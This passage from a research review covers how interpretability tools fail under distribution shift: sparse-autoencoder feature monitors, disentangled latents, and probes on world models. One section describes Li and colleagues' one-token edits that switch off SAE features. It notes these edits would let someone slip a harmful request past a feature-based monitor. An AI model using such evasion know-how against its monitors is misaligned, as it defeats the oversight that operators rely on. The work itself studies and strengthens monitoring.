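*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) used SAE features as monitors on a much simpler task. A language model should complete "When Mary and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to" with "Mary". Munigety trained an SAE on 2,000 sentences of this form, using GPT-2 small and 16 names. Every name had at least one feature that fired strongly when that name was the correct answer and weakly when it was the giver's. A monitor flagged a sentence when such a feature's activation exceeded a threshold.

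| Test sentences | AUROC | Correct flags | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original template | 1.00 | 100% | 1% |
| New places and objects | 1.00 | 100% | 3% |
| Reworded template | 1.00 | 100% | 4% |

The failure came entirely from the threshold, because the ranking stayed perfect. A higher threshold, chosen on a mixture that included the shifted sentences, gave a false-alarm rate of about zero and still caught 99% of the positives.

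The negative sentences did not contain the monitored name at all, so a feature that fired at any mention of Mary would also have achieved the perfect AUROC on shifted sentences. Munigety's earlier comparison of givers and recipients rules out this explanation only for the original template.

For eight names absent from the SAE's training sentences, three other features were the most active instead of the ten chosen earlier. One of the three covered Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate. The original ten had looked like the SAE's way of representing recipients only because the search had used the 16 training names.

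The features' influence on the output was also less stable than their firing. Deleting a feature lowered the model's preference for the matching name by 0.89 logits (the raw scores that determine a model's word probabilities) on the original template but by only 0.42 on the reworded one, even though the same features still fired strongly there. These results come from one small model and one sentence pattern, so the effect sizes may not carry over to larger systems.

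### Features that fail to fire

A list of passages that activate a feature leaves out the passages where the feature should have fired and didn't, so it gives evidence about precision but almost none about recall. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured these misses in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature and had it write ten new ones like them. The feature's *sensitivity* is the share of the new passages that activated it.

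They deliberately left out any written description of the feature. If a description is too broad, some texts that fit it shouldn't activate the feature, and the test would wrongly count those texts as the feature's failures. In early trials, adding descriptions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature.

The main test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well. But of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard measure of interpretability, 82 fired on at most half of their new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. With only ten texts per feature, chance accounts for some of the 82, but it can't plausibly account for the 23. A feature with a true sensitivity of 80% would fire on five or fewer of ten texts about 3% of the time.

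Bad test passages don't explain the result either. Human raters, who didn't know where each text came from, judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its usual examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it.

One known cause is *feature absorption*. Suppose an SAE has a feature for mathematics and a more specific one for algebra. Activating both on a passage about algebra incurs a larger sparsity penalty than activating only the algebra feature, so training may produce a mathematics feature that doesn't activate on algebra. The label "mathematics" would then fit nearly every passage that activates the feature, but the feature would miss passages about algebra.

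Zhang and colleagues measured absorption using the first letters of tokens, where the correct labels are certain. In an SAE with 65,000 features, 40 of them active at a time, the features for a letter did not fire on 35% of the tokens starting with that letter, and a more specific feature fired instead. Allowing 640 active features nearly removed absorption, but the main feature for a letter then fired on at least half the tokens of about nine different letters, and its precision was 0.16, compared with 0.80 in the sparser SAE. A simple probe on the model's activations identified the first letter with 95.8% accuracy, so the activations contained this information in both cases.

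Tian and colleagues similarly found that average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew wider. They excluded 79% of the features in the largest SAEs because the features were too rare to supply 15 examples or stopped firing on shortened passages. These exclusions may have favoured simpler features, so the share of insensitive features in the whole SAE remains unknown.

### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs and covering a concept

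A detector for one kind of object should not respond to unfamiliar inputs unless they are examples of that object. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three abilities that a single score can conflate: rejecting unfamiliar inputs that lie outside a concept, staying accurate on familiar inputs, and covering the full extent of a concept that was absent from training.

A feature that matches a concept label on the training data can stop matching it on new inputs because of the shape of the region where the feature is active. A ReLU feature is active wherever its weighted sum of activations plus an offset is positive, which means everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, however far from the training data. Requiring several features to be active at once selects a smaller region. But training adjusts the boundaries only to reconstruct the training data, so nothing ensures that they still match the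 concept far from that data.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether SAE features could reject unfamiliar inputs by generating artificial points outside the region occupied by their image data. They selected combinations of features that matched a concept while excluding such points. When artificial points made up 20% of the data, only 2.2% of them fell inside the selected regions. As the share of artificial points rose, the selected features' error on familiar images increased from 4.1% to 6.6% for ReLU SAEs and from 1.9% to 4.9% for Top-K SAEs. The artificial points lay in random directions, so they were probably easier to reject than real images of similar objects.

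To test coverage, they trained SAEs on nine kinds of image and left out a tenth, the tench, a freshwater fish. The best combination of ReLU features then detected tench with a precision of 0.94 but a recall of only 0.61, meaning it missed 39% of the tench. The detector would have looked excellent on a test containing only unfamiliar non-tench images, but a feature that never fired would also have passed that test.

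The partial success is still notable because the SAE was trained without tench images, and a combination of its features for other objects captured most of the concept. But Zhang and colleagues used labelled tench images to choose that combination. Someone who first encountered tench after deployment would not have known which features to combine.

### Changing one token

So far, nobody had chosen the new inputs to defeat a particular feature. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, did exactly that. They could replace one token of a text or add one at the end, and everything else had to stay the same. Within that limit they tested four scenarios:

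| Goal | All features together | One feature |
|---|---|---|
| Any change from the original | Make the set of most active features as different as possible | Switch off a strongly active feature, or switch on one of the least active |
| A change towards a chosen, unrelated text | Make the set resemble that of the other text | Switch on a feature that only the other text activates, or switch off one that only the original activates |

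For whole sets of features, they measured overlap, the share of the most active features that two texts have in common. The main results are for Gemma-2-9B and harmful requests of 10 to 20 tokens. Changing one token reduced the overlap with the original text to roughly 20–30%. In the targeted version, changing one token nearly doubled the overlap with an unrelated harmless text. They could change over 60% of the individual features they selected, and about 90% in the tests that tried to switch features off.

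The exception was switching on the least active features, which consistently failed. Li and colleagues suspect that many of these are dead, meaning that no input activates them. They also switched off some features they had selected for their clear published descriptions.

A feature can be right to change when the text is edited. If someone replaces "bomb" with "bread", a feature for weapons should switch off, and adding "not" can reverse the truth of a sentence. Li and colleagues assume that a small edit makes a small difference to meaning, which is usually but not always true. To support this assumption, they trained linear probes on the model's activations to detect a broad property of each text, such as whether a request was harmful or a review was positive. The edits increased the share of texts in which the probes missed the property by 0 to 4.5 percentage points. The features had changed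 a great deal while the broad property remained readable from the activations, so this again looks like a readout failure.

That evidence supports only a fairly narrow conclusion, because a text can remain harmful while its subject changes, and some of the altered features may have represented the subject. The tests on harmful requests showed that a probe may also respond to phrasing, which one new token barely affects. Labeling whether each selected feature's concept was present before and after the edit would show how many of the changes were errors.

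### Whether such inputs are too artificial to count

One objection is that ordinary users would almost never type these inputs, which came from a search for failures and often contain a token that makes no sense in context. Li and colleagues' control experiment partly supports this objection. They had a language model replace one word with a synonym, in 50 different ways per text, and measured the same quantities. None of the replacements switched off any of the strongly active features they had selected.

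The objection is largely right if the claim is about average divergence on ordinary text. There are more than 2.5 million ways to replace one token in a 15-token text, even counting only the 168,964 tokens in Gemma-2-2B's vocabulary that consist of English letters. A feature could fail on a few of these and still agree with its label on almost every text that people write.

The synonyms did, however, change the set of active features as a whole, with overlap with the original falling to between 66% and 73%, depending on the model and SAE. A summary of a text based on its top features is therefore unstable under ordinary rewording, and the objection that the inputs are artificial doesn't apply to this case.

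The rarity of such a text doesn't affect a claim about the worst case. If the stated range covers every text within one token of an ordinary one, a single failure makes the worst-case divergence high. The same problem arises when a company uses a feature to monitor its users, because someone who wants to hide a harmful request chooses the input and needs only one that the feature misses.

Li and colleagues' figures probably understate what an attacker could do. The researchers tried a change at each position in the text and averaged the results, whereas an attacker would keep the best one. They also ran every search on a single GPU and expect that more computation would make the attacks stronger. Where a search finds nothing, as with the least active features, a better search might still succeed. Only a mathematical proof that no permitted change works could rule that out.

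## Combinations of attributes absent from training

Finding the one-token edits that switched SAE features off took a search, but ordinary inputs can cause similar failures if they combine familiar attributes in an unfamiliar way. A *held-out-combination test* checks for this by removing some combinations of attribute values from training, while keeping every individual value, and then testing the model on the removed combinations.

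### Why the seen combinations reveal nothing

Suppose the training images contain blue squares, blue circles and yellow squares, but no yellow circles. Two latents might both seem to represent "circle":

| Image | Label | Latent for circles | Latent for blue circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | no | no | no |
| Blue circle | yes | yes | yes |
| Yellow square | no | no | no |
| Yellow circle (held out) | yes | yes | no |

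Both latents are 100% accurate on every cell that has training images, so sorting by cell, which exposed latent B in the waterbird example, would reveal no errors here. A larger test set from the same source would not reveal any either, because the training distribution contains no yellow circles.

A network could memorise each training combination separately, with one internal code for blue squares, another for blue circles and a third for yellow squares. Probes could then recover both shape and colour perfectly on those combinations. The network would have no code for a yellow circle, so the probes' answers would depend on which learned code its internal representation most resembled. With ten shapes and ten colours, memorising takes up to 100 codes, while coding shape and colour separately takes 20. That saving might favour separate codes, but a large network has room for all 100.

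### Separate latents for separate attributes

One proposed remedy is to give each attribute its own latent, which researchers call a *disentangled* representation. They often use *variational autoencoders* (VAEs), in which an encoder compresses an image into a few numbers, the latents, and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. A penalty pushes the distribution of the latents towards a fixed one in which they are independent. The β-VAE multiplies this penalty by a factor β, and raising β is meant to make the latents more disentangled.

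*Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016) argued that a model that has learned how attributes combine should be able to recombine values from its training data. Early results were encouraging. In *Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018), a VAE variant could still reconstruct handwritten digits such as a thick 7 or a narrow 0 after retraining on data without those combinations.

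Most of this work used datasets in which the attributes varied independently. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, asked what happens when they don't. In their main example, from a dataset of simple 3D scenes called Shapes3D, larger objects tended to appear at larger viewing angles. They sampled the two values c₁ and c₂ from

p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / (2σ²))

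where α puts the two on the same scale. A small σ keeps nearly all the images close to a line on which size and angle rise together. The other attributes varied independently. For each σ they trained 180 models, covering six kinds of VAE, and calculated how hard it was to separate each pair of attributes in the latents. Higher scores mean more entanglement.

| σ | Size and angle | Median of the other pairs |
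|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (strongest correlation) | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| No correlation | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The training objective partly explains this. A VAE with one latent for size and another for angle models the two as independent, so it assigns probability to large objects at small angles, which the data don't contain. Träuble and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a model with independent latents can match correlated data perfectly only if it is entangled. When the correlation was strong, they typically found that one latent encoded position along the line of correlation and another encoded distance from it.

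A simplified calculation shows how this affects agreement. Let s and a be size and angle, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation ρ, and suppose the two latents are s + a and s − a. The best linear estimate of size from the first latent alone is (s + a)/2 for any ρ, and its R-squared is (1 + ρ)/2. At ρ = 0.95 this is 0.975, so the first latent appears to measure size very well. The R-squared drops to 0.5 when size and angle are independent, and to 0.025 at ρ = −0.95. The two latents together still determine size exactly, because half their sum is s, so a probe that used only the first latent would have a readout failure.

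Träuble and colleagues found evidence that entangled latents can generalize to combinations of attributes absent from training. They took the most disentangled of the 180 models trained with the strongest correlation and gave it combinations of size and angle whose training probability was numerically zero. The model reconstructed them correctly. In a plot of its two entangled latents, lines of equal size and lines of equal angle formed a tilted grid, and the new combinations fell where an extension of that grid would place them. The plot shows only one model.

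Träuble and colleagues used 100 labelled images to fit a linear regression from the two latents to size and angle, then replaced the latents with the regression's predictions. This lowered the average entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17. The method failed in some settings, for example when an attribute such as colour had no natural order.

### Whether disentanglement scores predict success

Researchers have devised many scores for disentanglement. *DCI*, for example, trains a classifier to predict each attribute from the latents and measures the extent to which each latent matters for only one attribute. The *mutual information gap* (MIG) compares the two latents that carry the most information about an attribute. Developers still use such scores to compare new methods, as Jung, Lee and Hong (2025) do in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*. The scores are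 a reasonable guide to performance on new combinations of attributes only if models with higher scores handle those combinations better.

The evidence that disentangled latents help models generalize to unseen combinations is mixed, partly because held-out combinations vary so much in difficulty. Montero et al. (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, concluded that disentangled latents are not sufficient for the harder kinds of generalization. Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) explain in *Lost in Latent Space* that highly disentangled VAEs had succeeded when the training data lacked just one combination of all the attributes, such as a square of one particular size, angle and position. The VAEs failed when the data lacked every combination of some subset, such as all squares in the right half of the image. The outcome was the same when Montero et al. supplied perfectly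 disentangled latents by hand.

Schott et al. widened the comparison to 17 learning approaches in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021). The models had moderate success on some artificial datasets but did much worse on more realistic images and harder conditions. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) similarly found that encoders were unreliable under shift, however disentangled they were. But some of its test images had colours absent from training, and the VAE reconstructed those objects in colours from the training data. Because these colours were new values, a model could fail on them even if it recombined old values perfectly.

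Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, measured how disentanglement scores relate to generalization to new combinations of attributes. They trained VAEs on 10% of the images in dSprites, a dataset of simple 2D shapes, and tested linear probes on the other 90%, all of which were new combinations. Four disentanglement scores, including DCI and MIG, had no positive correlation with the probes' results. Raising β increased the scores but made the results worse, and in most cases β = 0 worked best. Probes on the layers just before or after the latents designed to be disentangled often did better than probes on those latents.

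This was a mild version of the test because a model that had memorised pairs of attributes could still have done well. dSprites has three shapes and six sizes, so each pair of shape and size appeared in about a thousand training images. Only the full combination of shape, size, angle and position was new.

Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, removed whole pairs. They chose a shape and a size, trained a model on all the images without that pair, and then trained a small neural network to predict the attributes from the model's latents. They tested it only on the missing pair and repeated this for several pairs in each of three datasets. To correct for guessing, they reported (a − r)/(1 − r), where a is accuracy and r is chance, and counted negative values as zero. These are the results for the β-VAE:

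| Dataset | Attribute | Random split | Held-out pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Shape | 82.4% | 0% |
| dSprites | Size | 66.2% | 61.6% |
| 3dshapes (another name for Shapes3D) | Shape | 96.3% | 33.0% |
| 3dshapes | Size | 96.9% | 67.7% |
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | Shape | 90.5% | 89.0% |
| MPI3D | Size | 77.4% | 3.7% |

Training with labels for every attribute didn't help a model called MTD generalize to held-out pairs. It scored 100% for both shape and size on a random split of 3dshapes, but 0% for shape and 0.5% for size on the held-out pairs.

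Accuracy usually fell much more for one attribute than for the other, and the number of values each attribute can take may explain which. MPI3D has only two sizes, so if the training data lack small cubes, a network can learn that all cubes are large and will then get the size of a small cube wrong. But knowing that an object is small rules out only one of several shapes. dSprites has three shapes and six sizes, so removing a pair leaves two possible shapes at that size but five possible sizes for that shape. In that dataset, shape was the attribute that failed. The ordering in the table had only one exception across the seven models and three datasets.

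If this explanation is right, removing a combination also creates a spurious correlate, much as pairing each bird species with one background did. Either the encoder or the classifier could have learned it. The random split doesn't show which, because both then see every combination. Mahon and colleagues repeated the test with a linear classifier, which they argued couldn't learn the correlate, and concluded from its poor results that the classifier had not caused the failure. But for four of the six models tested this way, the linear classifier recovered the size of held-out 3dshapes objects better than the neural-network classifier did. For one of the four, PartedVAE, the linear classifier scored 84.2% and the neural network 19.1%. The latents must have contained more information about size than the neural network used, so at least part of that failure came from the classifier.

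Mahon and colleagues also identified two flaws in earlier scores. First, most scores could choose the same latent to represent two attributes. For example, a latent might be 0 for blue squares, 1 for yellow circles, and randomly 0 or 1 for blue circles and yellow squares. It would then predict both colour and shape with 75% accuracy, so it could be chosen for both. Second, the scores can miss information that is spread across latents. If an attribute is present exactly when two latents differ, neither latent alone gives any information about it, but together they determine it.

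Their alternatives begin by assigning each attribute a different latent. *Single-neuron classification* measures how well that latent alone predicts the attribute. *Neuron knockout* measures how much a classifier loses when that latent is removed and all the others remain. These are the correlations with accuracy on held-out pairs:

| Score | All three datasets | 3dshapes only |
|---|---|---|
| Single-neuron classification | 0.85 | 0.85 |
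| Neuron knockout | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| MIG | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| DCI | 0.49 | 0.72 |

Mahon and colleagues present this as evidence against Montero and colleagues, who had judged generalization by how well the decoder reconstructed the images. A decoder's errors don't show what the encoder represented. That objection doesn't apply to Xu and colleagues, who also tested the latents with classifiers and found no benefit from higher scores.

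The two results may both be correct. Xu and colleagues varied β within two kinds of VAE, while Mahon and colleagues compared six models with very different designs, and a score might distinguish between designs without being a useful target for tuning one. The positive evidence is also limited. Mahon and colleagues consider the correlations within dSprites and MPI3D uninformative because accuracy on both was so close to chance. That leaves six models on one dataset, where the new score barely beat MIG. Average scores can also miss local problems. Träuble and colleagues found that standard scores computed over all attributes didn't reveal the entanglement of size and angle.

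### When separate factors go in but don't survive

A model can fail on new combinations even when nothing is wrong with its latents. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows how this happens, using a task simple enough to follow layer by layer. A network receives two coordinates, x and y, and must draw a blurred dot at that position. Liang and colleagues removed all training images with a dot in a large central square. The network still saw every value of x and every value of y, but not the pairs inside the square.

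The network did not need to learn disentangled latents, because they were supplied as inputs. Separate input neurons carried x and y, so the inputs agreed perfectly with the true coordinates everywhere, including the central square. The network still failed with all of the several coordinate encodings tested. When asked for a dot in the square, it drew several dots, in positions that matched the requested x or the requested y but not both.

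For a new pair (x, y), the network's output was approximately the sum of two other outputs, one for the requested x with an average of the y inputs, and one for the requested y with an average of the x inputs. Liang and colleagues interpret this as memorisation, with the network storing whole training images and overlaying those that shared a coordinate with the request.

To find where the separation broke down, they examined how each layer's activations responded to small changes in the coordinates. Let g_xx and g_yy be the squared sizes of the responses to x and to y, and let g_xy be the overlap between the two responses (their dot product). They defined

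factorization = 1 − |g_xy| / (|g_xx| + |g_yy|)

The score is 1 if the responses are at right angles and 0.5, the minimum, if they are identical. It fell with depth, as did the R-squared of linear probes for x and y. The later layers also stretched and compressed the space of positions, especially in the missing region. The network must expand a few coordinates into a grid of pixels, and training constrains this expansion only at positions in the data. The later layers can therefore overwrite the separation in the inputs without raising the training error.

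Liang and colleagues restored generalization in two ways, both of which forced the network to draw each coordinate separately in pixel space. They call this *forced rendering*.

One approach changed the architecture so that each value of x and each value of y had its own image-sized grid of weights, and added penalties that favoured grids built from a few simple patterns. The grids turned into stripes, with a vertical stripe for x = 14 and a horizontal one for y = 14, and the network could find the dot where they crossed. Without the penalties, the same architecture had the lowest error of any version on seen positions and the highest on missing ones. Choosing a version by its error on seen positions would therefore have selected the one that did worst on the missing positions.

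In the other approach, Liang and colleagues changed only the training data, adding images of single stripes that each showed one coordinate without the other. A network trained on stripes alone drew a cross at new positions. When the training data also included a small number of ordinary dots from outside the missing region, the network learned to draw a dot inside that region instead. Adding stripes also greatly reduced the number of training images needed to reach 90% accuracy on images N pixels wide, from proportional to N³ with dots alone to proportional to N.

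*Spatial Broadcast Decoder* (2019) reports an earlier result that fits this account. A VAE whose decoder receives the coordinates of every pixel as an extra input generalized almost perfectly to circles in a central region absent from training, while a VAE with a conventional decoder had highly entangled latents. Because the first decoder is given the coordinates, it doesn't have to construct the image space from a few latent values.

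Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their task is a toy and don't claim that either remedy works everywhere. Position is unusually easy to draw separately because a stripe can show one coordinate, but there is no obvious way to draw "old" without drawing an old thing. Attributes can also interact, so that changing one alters how another appears. In *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz (2026) describe the relationship between disentanglement and generalization as still unclear. Their component, which explicitly binds each value to its attribute, had lower error than ordinary attention on held-out combinations of interacting attributes. They too supplied the attributes by hand, and they compared only single layers.

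### The same concept in unrelated images

Large vision models train on photographs that nobody sorted by attribute, so researchers can't easily tell which combinations are missing. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) instead tested whether a concept learned from one kind of image, or *regime*, carries over to another. For the change from two to three, the regimes were handwritten digits, raised fingers, rendered spheres and dots. For the change from clean to dirty, they included carpets and kitchens. The study covered 46 models and ten concepts.

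Counterfactual pairs would have been ideal, but they are harder to get with images than with text. A handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3 also differ in slant, thickness and style. Sonthalia and colleagues therefore matched existing images. Within each regime, they took equal numbers of twos and threes and computed the model's *embedding* of each image, the list of numbers in the model's final layer. They then paired each two with a different three so that the total distance between paired embeddings was as small as possible, which is known as an *optimal assignment*.

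Suppose images A and B are twos, images C and D are threes, and the distances are 1 for A–C, 2 for A–D, 2 for B–C and 6 for B–D. Pairing the closest images, A and C, leaves B with D, for a total distance of 7. Pairing A with D and B with C gives a total of 4, so the method uses those pairs.

These pairs are only approximate counterfactuals. The best available partner may still have a different style, and in the example the most similar images aren't paired. The distances also come from the model under test, so if its embeddings don't encode slant, the matching won't account for it either.

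The concept direction is the average of the differences between the embedding of each two and that of its paired three, with the two subtracted from the three. This average equals the mean embedding of the threes minus the mean embedding of the twos, as in Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean probe, no matter how the images are paired. If the threes in the sample happen to be thicker than the twos, the direction will include thickness. The pairing affects only how closely the individual differences line up with the average.

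Sonthalia and colleagues measured that alignment by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They compared each pair's difference with the average of the other differences in the same regime, and then with the direction from another regime. The baseline used random pairs of images from all the regimes for that concept.

| Change of concept | Above baseline within regimes | Above baseline across regimes |
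|---|---|---|
| Two to three | 100.0% | 46.9% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| Young to old | 100.0% | 94.6% |
| Dog to horse | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| All ten concepts | 99.1% | 52.2% |

Nearly every model had a consistent direction for a concept within each regime, but the direction often differed between regimes. Sonthalia and colleagues call this *fragmented linearity*. They suggest that dogs and horses transfer well because their shapes remain recognizable in both photographs and sketches, whereas three fingers and a written 3 share almost no visual features.

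The models also differed. In one trained to classify labelled images, 8 of the 12 comparisons across regimes for "two to three" were indistinguishable from the baseline. In a CLIP model, which learns to match images with captions, all 12 were above it. Captions may help because the word "three" can accompany any of these images, but the study didn't test that explanation. Similarity can also be above the baseline and still be low. The CLIP model's cosine similarities were only 0.08 to 0.29 across regimes, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within them, and a cosine of 0.08 corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees.

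Ordinary cosines explained only about half the variation in how well truth probes transferred, so a small cosine doesn't prove that a probe will fail. Sonthalia and colleagues therefore also used the direction from one regime to classify images in another. For the three concepts they plotted, accuracy was higher in models whose directions agreed more across regimes. They set the decision threshold using ten labelled images from the new regime, five of each class, so this test would not reveal a failure of the original threshold.

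## Decoding physical state from learned world models

The probes described so far read latents computed from a real input, such as a photograph or a prompt. A *latent world model* also computes latents for future moments. Its encoder turns observations, usually a few recent camera images, into a latent vector. Its dynamics model predicts the next latent vector from that vector and an action. Feeding each prediction back into the dynamics model gives a *rollout*, a forecast many steps long. A robot's planning software can compare the rollouts of many action sequences before the robot moves.

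Researchers usually fit probes for physical state, such as the position of a cart, on *encoded latents*. The encoder computes these from real observations, so the true state is available as a label. They then apply the same probes to *predicted latents* to read the model's forecast. This is a distribution shift even if the environment has not changed, because the dynamics model can produce vectors that the encoder never would.

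Suppose two numbers in every encoded latent both equal the cart's position. A probe that averages them recovers the position exactly, and so does one that computes 100 times the first minus 99 times the second. Now suppose the cart will be at 3.0 and the dynamics model predicts 3.1 and 3.0 for the two numbers. The first probe gives 3.05, while the second gives 13. The usual test, R-squared on encoded latents, can't distinguish the probes because both score 1. A penalty on large weights would rule out the second probe here, but nonlinear probes can fail in less obvious ways.

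An error in a decoded forecast can come from the dynamics model predicting the wrong future or from the probe incorrectly decoding a latent state unlike those it was trained on.

### Faithful models and latent rollout consistency

One way to avoid the second problem is to compare latents directly, without a probe. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, begin by defining a *faithful* model. Let f be the environment's true transition from one state to the next, and let f̂ be the learned dynamics model. Let r be the map from a state to its latent, which consists of observing the state and encoding the observation. A faithful model satisfies

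f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every state s and action a

The definition requires that encoding a state and then predicting one step ahead give the same latent as letting the environment take the step and encoding the result. It also requires r to map different states to different latents. Otherwise, an encoder that mapped every state to the same vector would qualify.

To measure how far a model departs from the equation, they start a rollout from a real observation, supply the recorded actions, and compare the predicted latent after H steps with the encoding of what actually happened. *Latent rollout consistency* (LRC) is the R-squared of that comparison. They average it over the latent's coordinates, weighted by each coordinate's variance, and the average simplifies to

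LRC(H) = 1 − Σ‖z_H − ẑ_H‖² / Σ‖z_H − z̄_H‖²

Here z_H is the encoded latent, ẑ_H the predicted one, z̄_H the mean encoded latent, and the sums run over test episodes.

Because LRC weights coordinates by their variance, it can be high even when the model predicts a low-variance coordinate poorly. If one coordinate has a variance of 99 and the model predicts it perfectly, while another has a variance of 1 and the model only predicts its mean, LRC is 0.99. The second coordinate might be the one that encodes velocity. LRC also measures agreement on only one distribution, here 1,000 episodes of random actions, whereas the definition of faithfulness covers every state and action.

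The physical state can be perfectly decodable from a model's latents even when the model predicts future states badly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed this in a controlled test on CartPole, where a controller moves a cart to swing a pole upright and balance it. They used the true state as the latent and the real simulator as the dynamics model, then added increasing noise to the simulator's predictions. A planner tried 50 random action sequences on this noisy simulator and carried out the start of the best one. As the noise grew, LRC and reward fell together, but the R-squared for decoding the state stayed at 1 because the decoder was tested on real states and the noise affected only predicted ones. The test used no learned model, so it doesn't show how often trained models have this problem.

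LRC can also be misleading. Adding noise to the encoder while keeping the predictions exact made LRC collapse, but reward could stay high.

They then trained three kinds of world model on CartPole, Pendulum (swinging up a pole with a motor at its pivot) and Reacher (moving a two-jointed arm to a target). DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its observations and predict rewards. TD-MPC2 predicts rewards without reconstructing anything. LeWM, short for LeWorldModel, learns only to predict its own next latent, and a separate planner uses it afterwards. Each model received either the true state or camera images. These are some of the CartPole results:

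| Model | Input | LRC, 10 steps | LRC, 30 steps | Velocity error | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | True state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 1.2% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2 | One image and true velocity | 79.5% | 5.0% | 1.8% | 865 |
| LeWM | True state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.7% | 757 |
| LeWM | One image and true velocity | 99.3% | 94.4% | 1.3% | 195 |

Velocity error is a nonlinear probe's error on encoded latents, as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled labels. In the second row, the probe recovered velocity almost perfectly and the controller did nearly as well as with the true state, yet the 30-step rollouts were barely better than guessing the mean. In the last row, the rollouts were good but the reward was poor.

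TD-MPC2 trains its controller together with the world model, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the controller's own networks may compensate for bad predictions. LeWM has no such networks. Swinging the pole up takes longer than 30 steps, so the planner couldn't complete the movement even with an LRC of 94.4% at that horizon.

LeWM with true-state inputs solved CartPole with an LRC of 99.9%, so their abstract's claim that none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the environment is too strong for that case. The claim describes the image-based models better. Across the three environments, probes recovered positions from encoded latents with errors of 0–7% in most conditions, but velocities with errors of 3–22%, and the errors were much larger for models trained on images. Supplying the true velocity improved the rollouts of TD-MPC2 and LeWM but not those of DreamerV3.

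Velocity was only part of the problem. Another CartPole experiment replaced the images with the five state variables, passed through zero to three layers of invertible scrambling. LeWM solved the task with no layers or one, and failed with two or more. The probe's position error was about 0.5% with one layer and just over 1.5% with two, a difference that is easy to miss in a table of probe results. Some training objectives provably recover the true state under certain assumptions, but here training didn't produce an adequate model with two or more layers, even though the input still contained all the information.

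### Recoverable state in the wrong geometry

A planner for LeWM usually encodes an image of the goal and chooses the action sequence whose predicted final latent is closest to the goal's latent. It therefore depends on distances between latents, which a probe can ignore.

Suppose the true state has two coordinates, x and y, and the latent is (x, 10y). A linear probe recovers both coordinates perfectly. The goal is at (0, 0). Plan A would end at (3, 0) and plan B at (0, 1), so B would end closer to the goal. In the latent space, however, A's distance from the goal is 3 and B's is 10, so the planner chooses A.

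Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, give a condition under which this can't happen. Suppose the encoder multiplies every relevant distance by a factor between μ and L, and the predicted final latent is never more than ε from the correct one. If plan i would end at a true distance c_i from the goal and plan j at a larger distance c_j, the planner ranks them correctly whenever

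μ·c_j > L·c_i + 2ε

In the example, μ is 1, L is 10 and ε is 0, so the guarantee applies only if one plan ends more than ten times as far from the goal as the other. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The paper doesn't estimate the constants for its own models.

The table compares variants of LeWM on PushT, a task in which the agent must push a T-shaped block into place. The extra training objectives required the latents to predict actions. "Rank correlation" measures how closely the ranking of 64 random plans by latent distance matches their ranking by true final distance from the goal.

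| Variant | State probe R-squared | Rank correlation | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.90 | 0.280 | 49.3% |
| Also predicts the action between two latents | 0.89 | 0.420 | 64.0% |
| Also predicts that action, the action towards a goal, and stand-ins for reward and value | 0.89 | 0.410 | 71.3% |
| Also predicts that action and the action towards a goal | 0.90 | 0.412 | 92.7% |

The state probe couldn't have identified the best variant. Scores on two other probes, which predicted actions from the latents, differed by at most about 0.03 across variants. Rank correlation separates LeWM from the other three variants, but those three have almost the same value even though their success rates range from 64.0% to 92.7%, so it explains only part of the difference in success rates. It was also close to zero for every variant once the planner had narrowed its search to final candidates with similar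 latent distances.

The size of the gap depends on how long the models trained. Each variant in the table comes from one training run with a single pass through the data. After ten passes, the best variant reached 98.7%, and Wang and colleagues cite a published result of 96% for LeWM. Longer training apparently fixed most of the problem with LeWM's latents, but nobody could have detected that problem from the probe's score of 0.90.

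### Searching ordinary starting states

A world model can also predict badly in particular situations despite a good average score. The search for failures in the tests on sparse-autoencoder features used odd one-token edits, whereas Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Where World Models Break*, searched only starting states that the environment would ordinarily accept. They call this *natural-input failure discovery*.

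The LeWM experiment on PushT used five possible values for each of the six coordinates that place the agent, the block and the goal. Removing arrangements with objects too close together left 12,016 starting states. Each state's score was the average of the four largest errors across eight random seeds. For each seed, the model and the simulator ran from that state, and a probe decoded the model's final prediction. A search could test at most 64 states.

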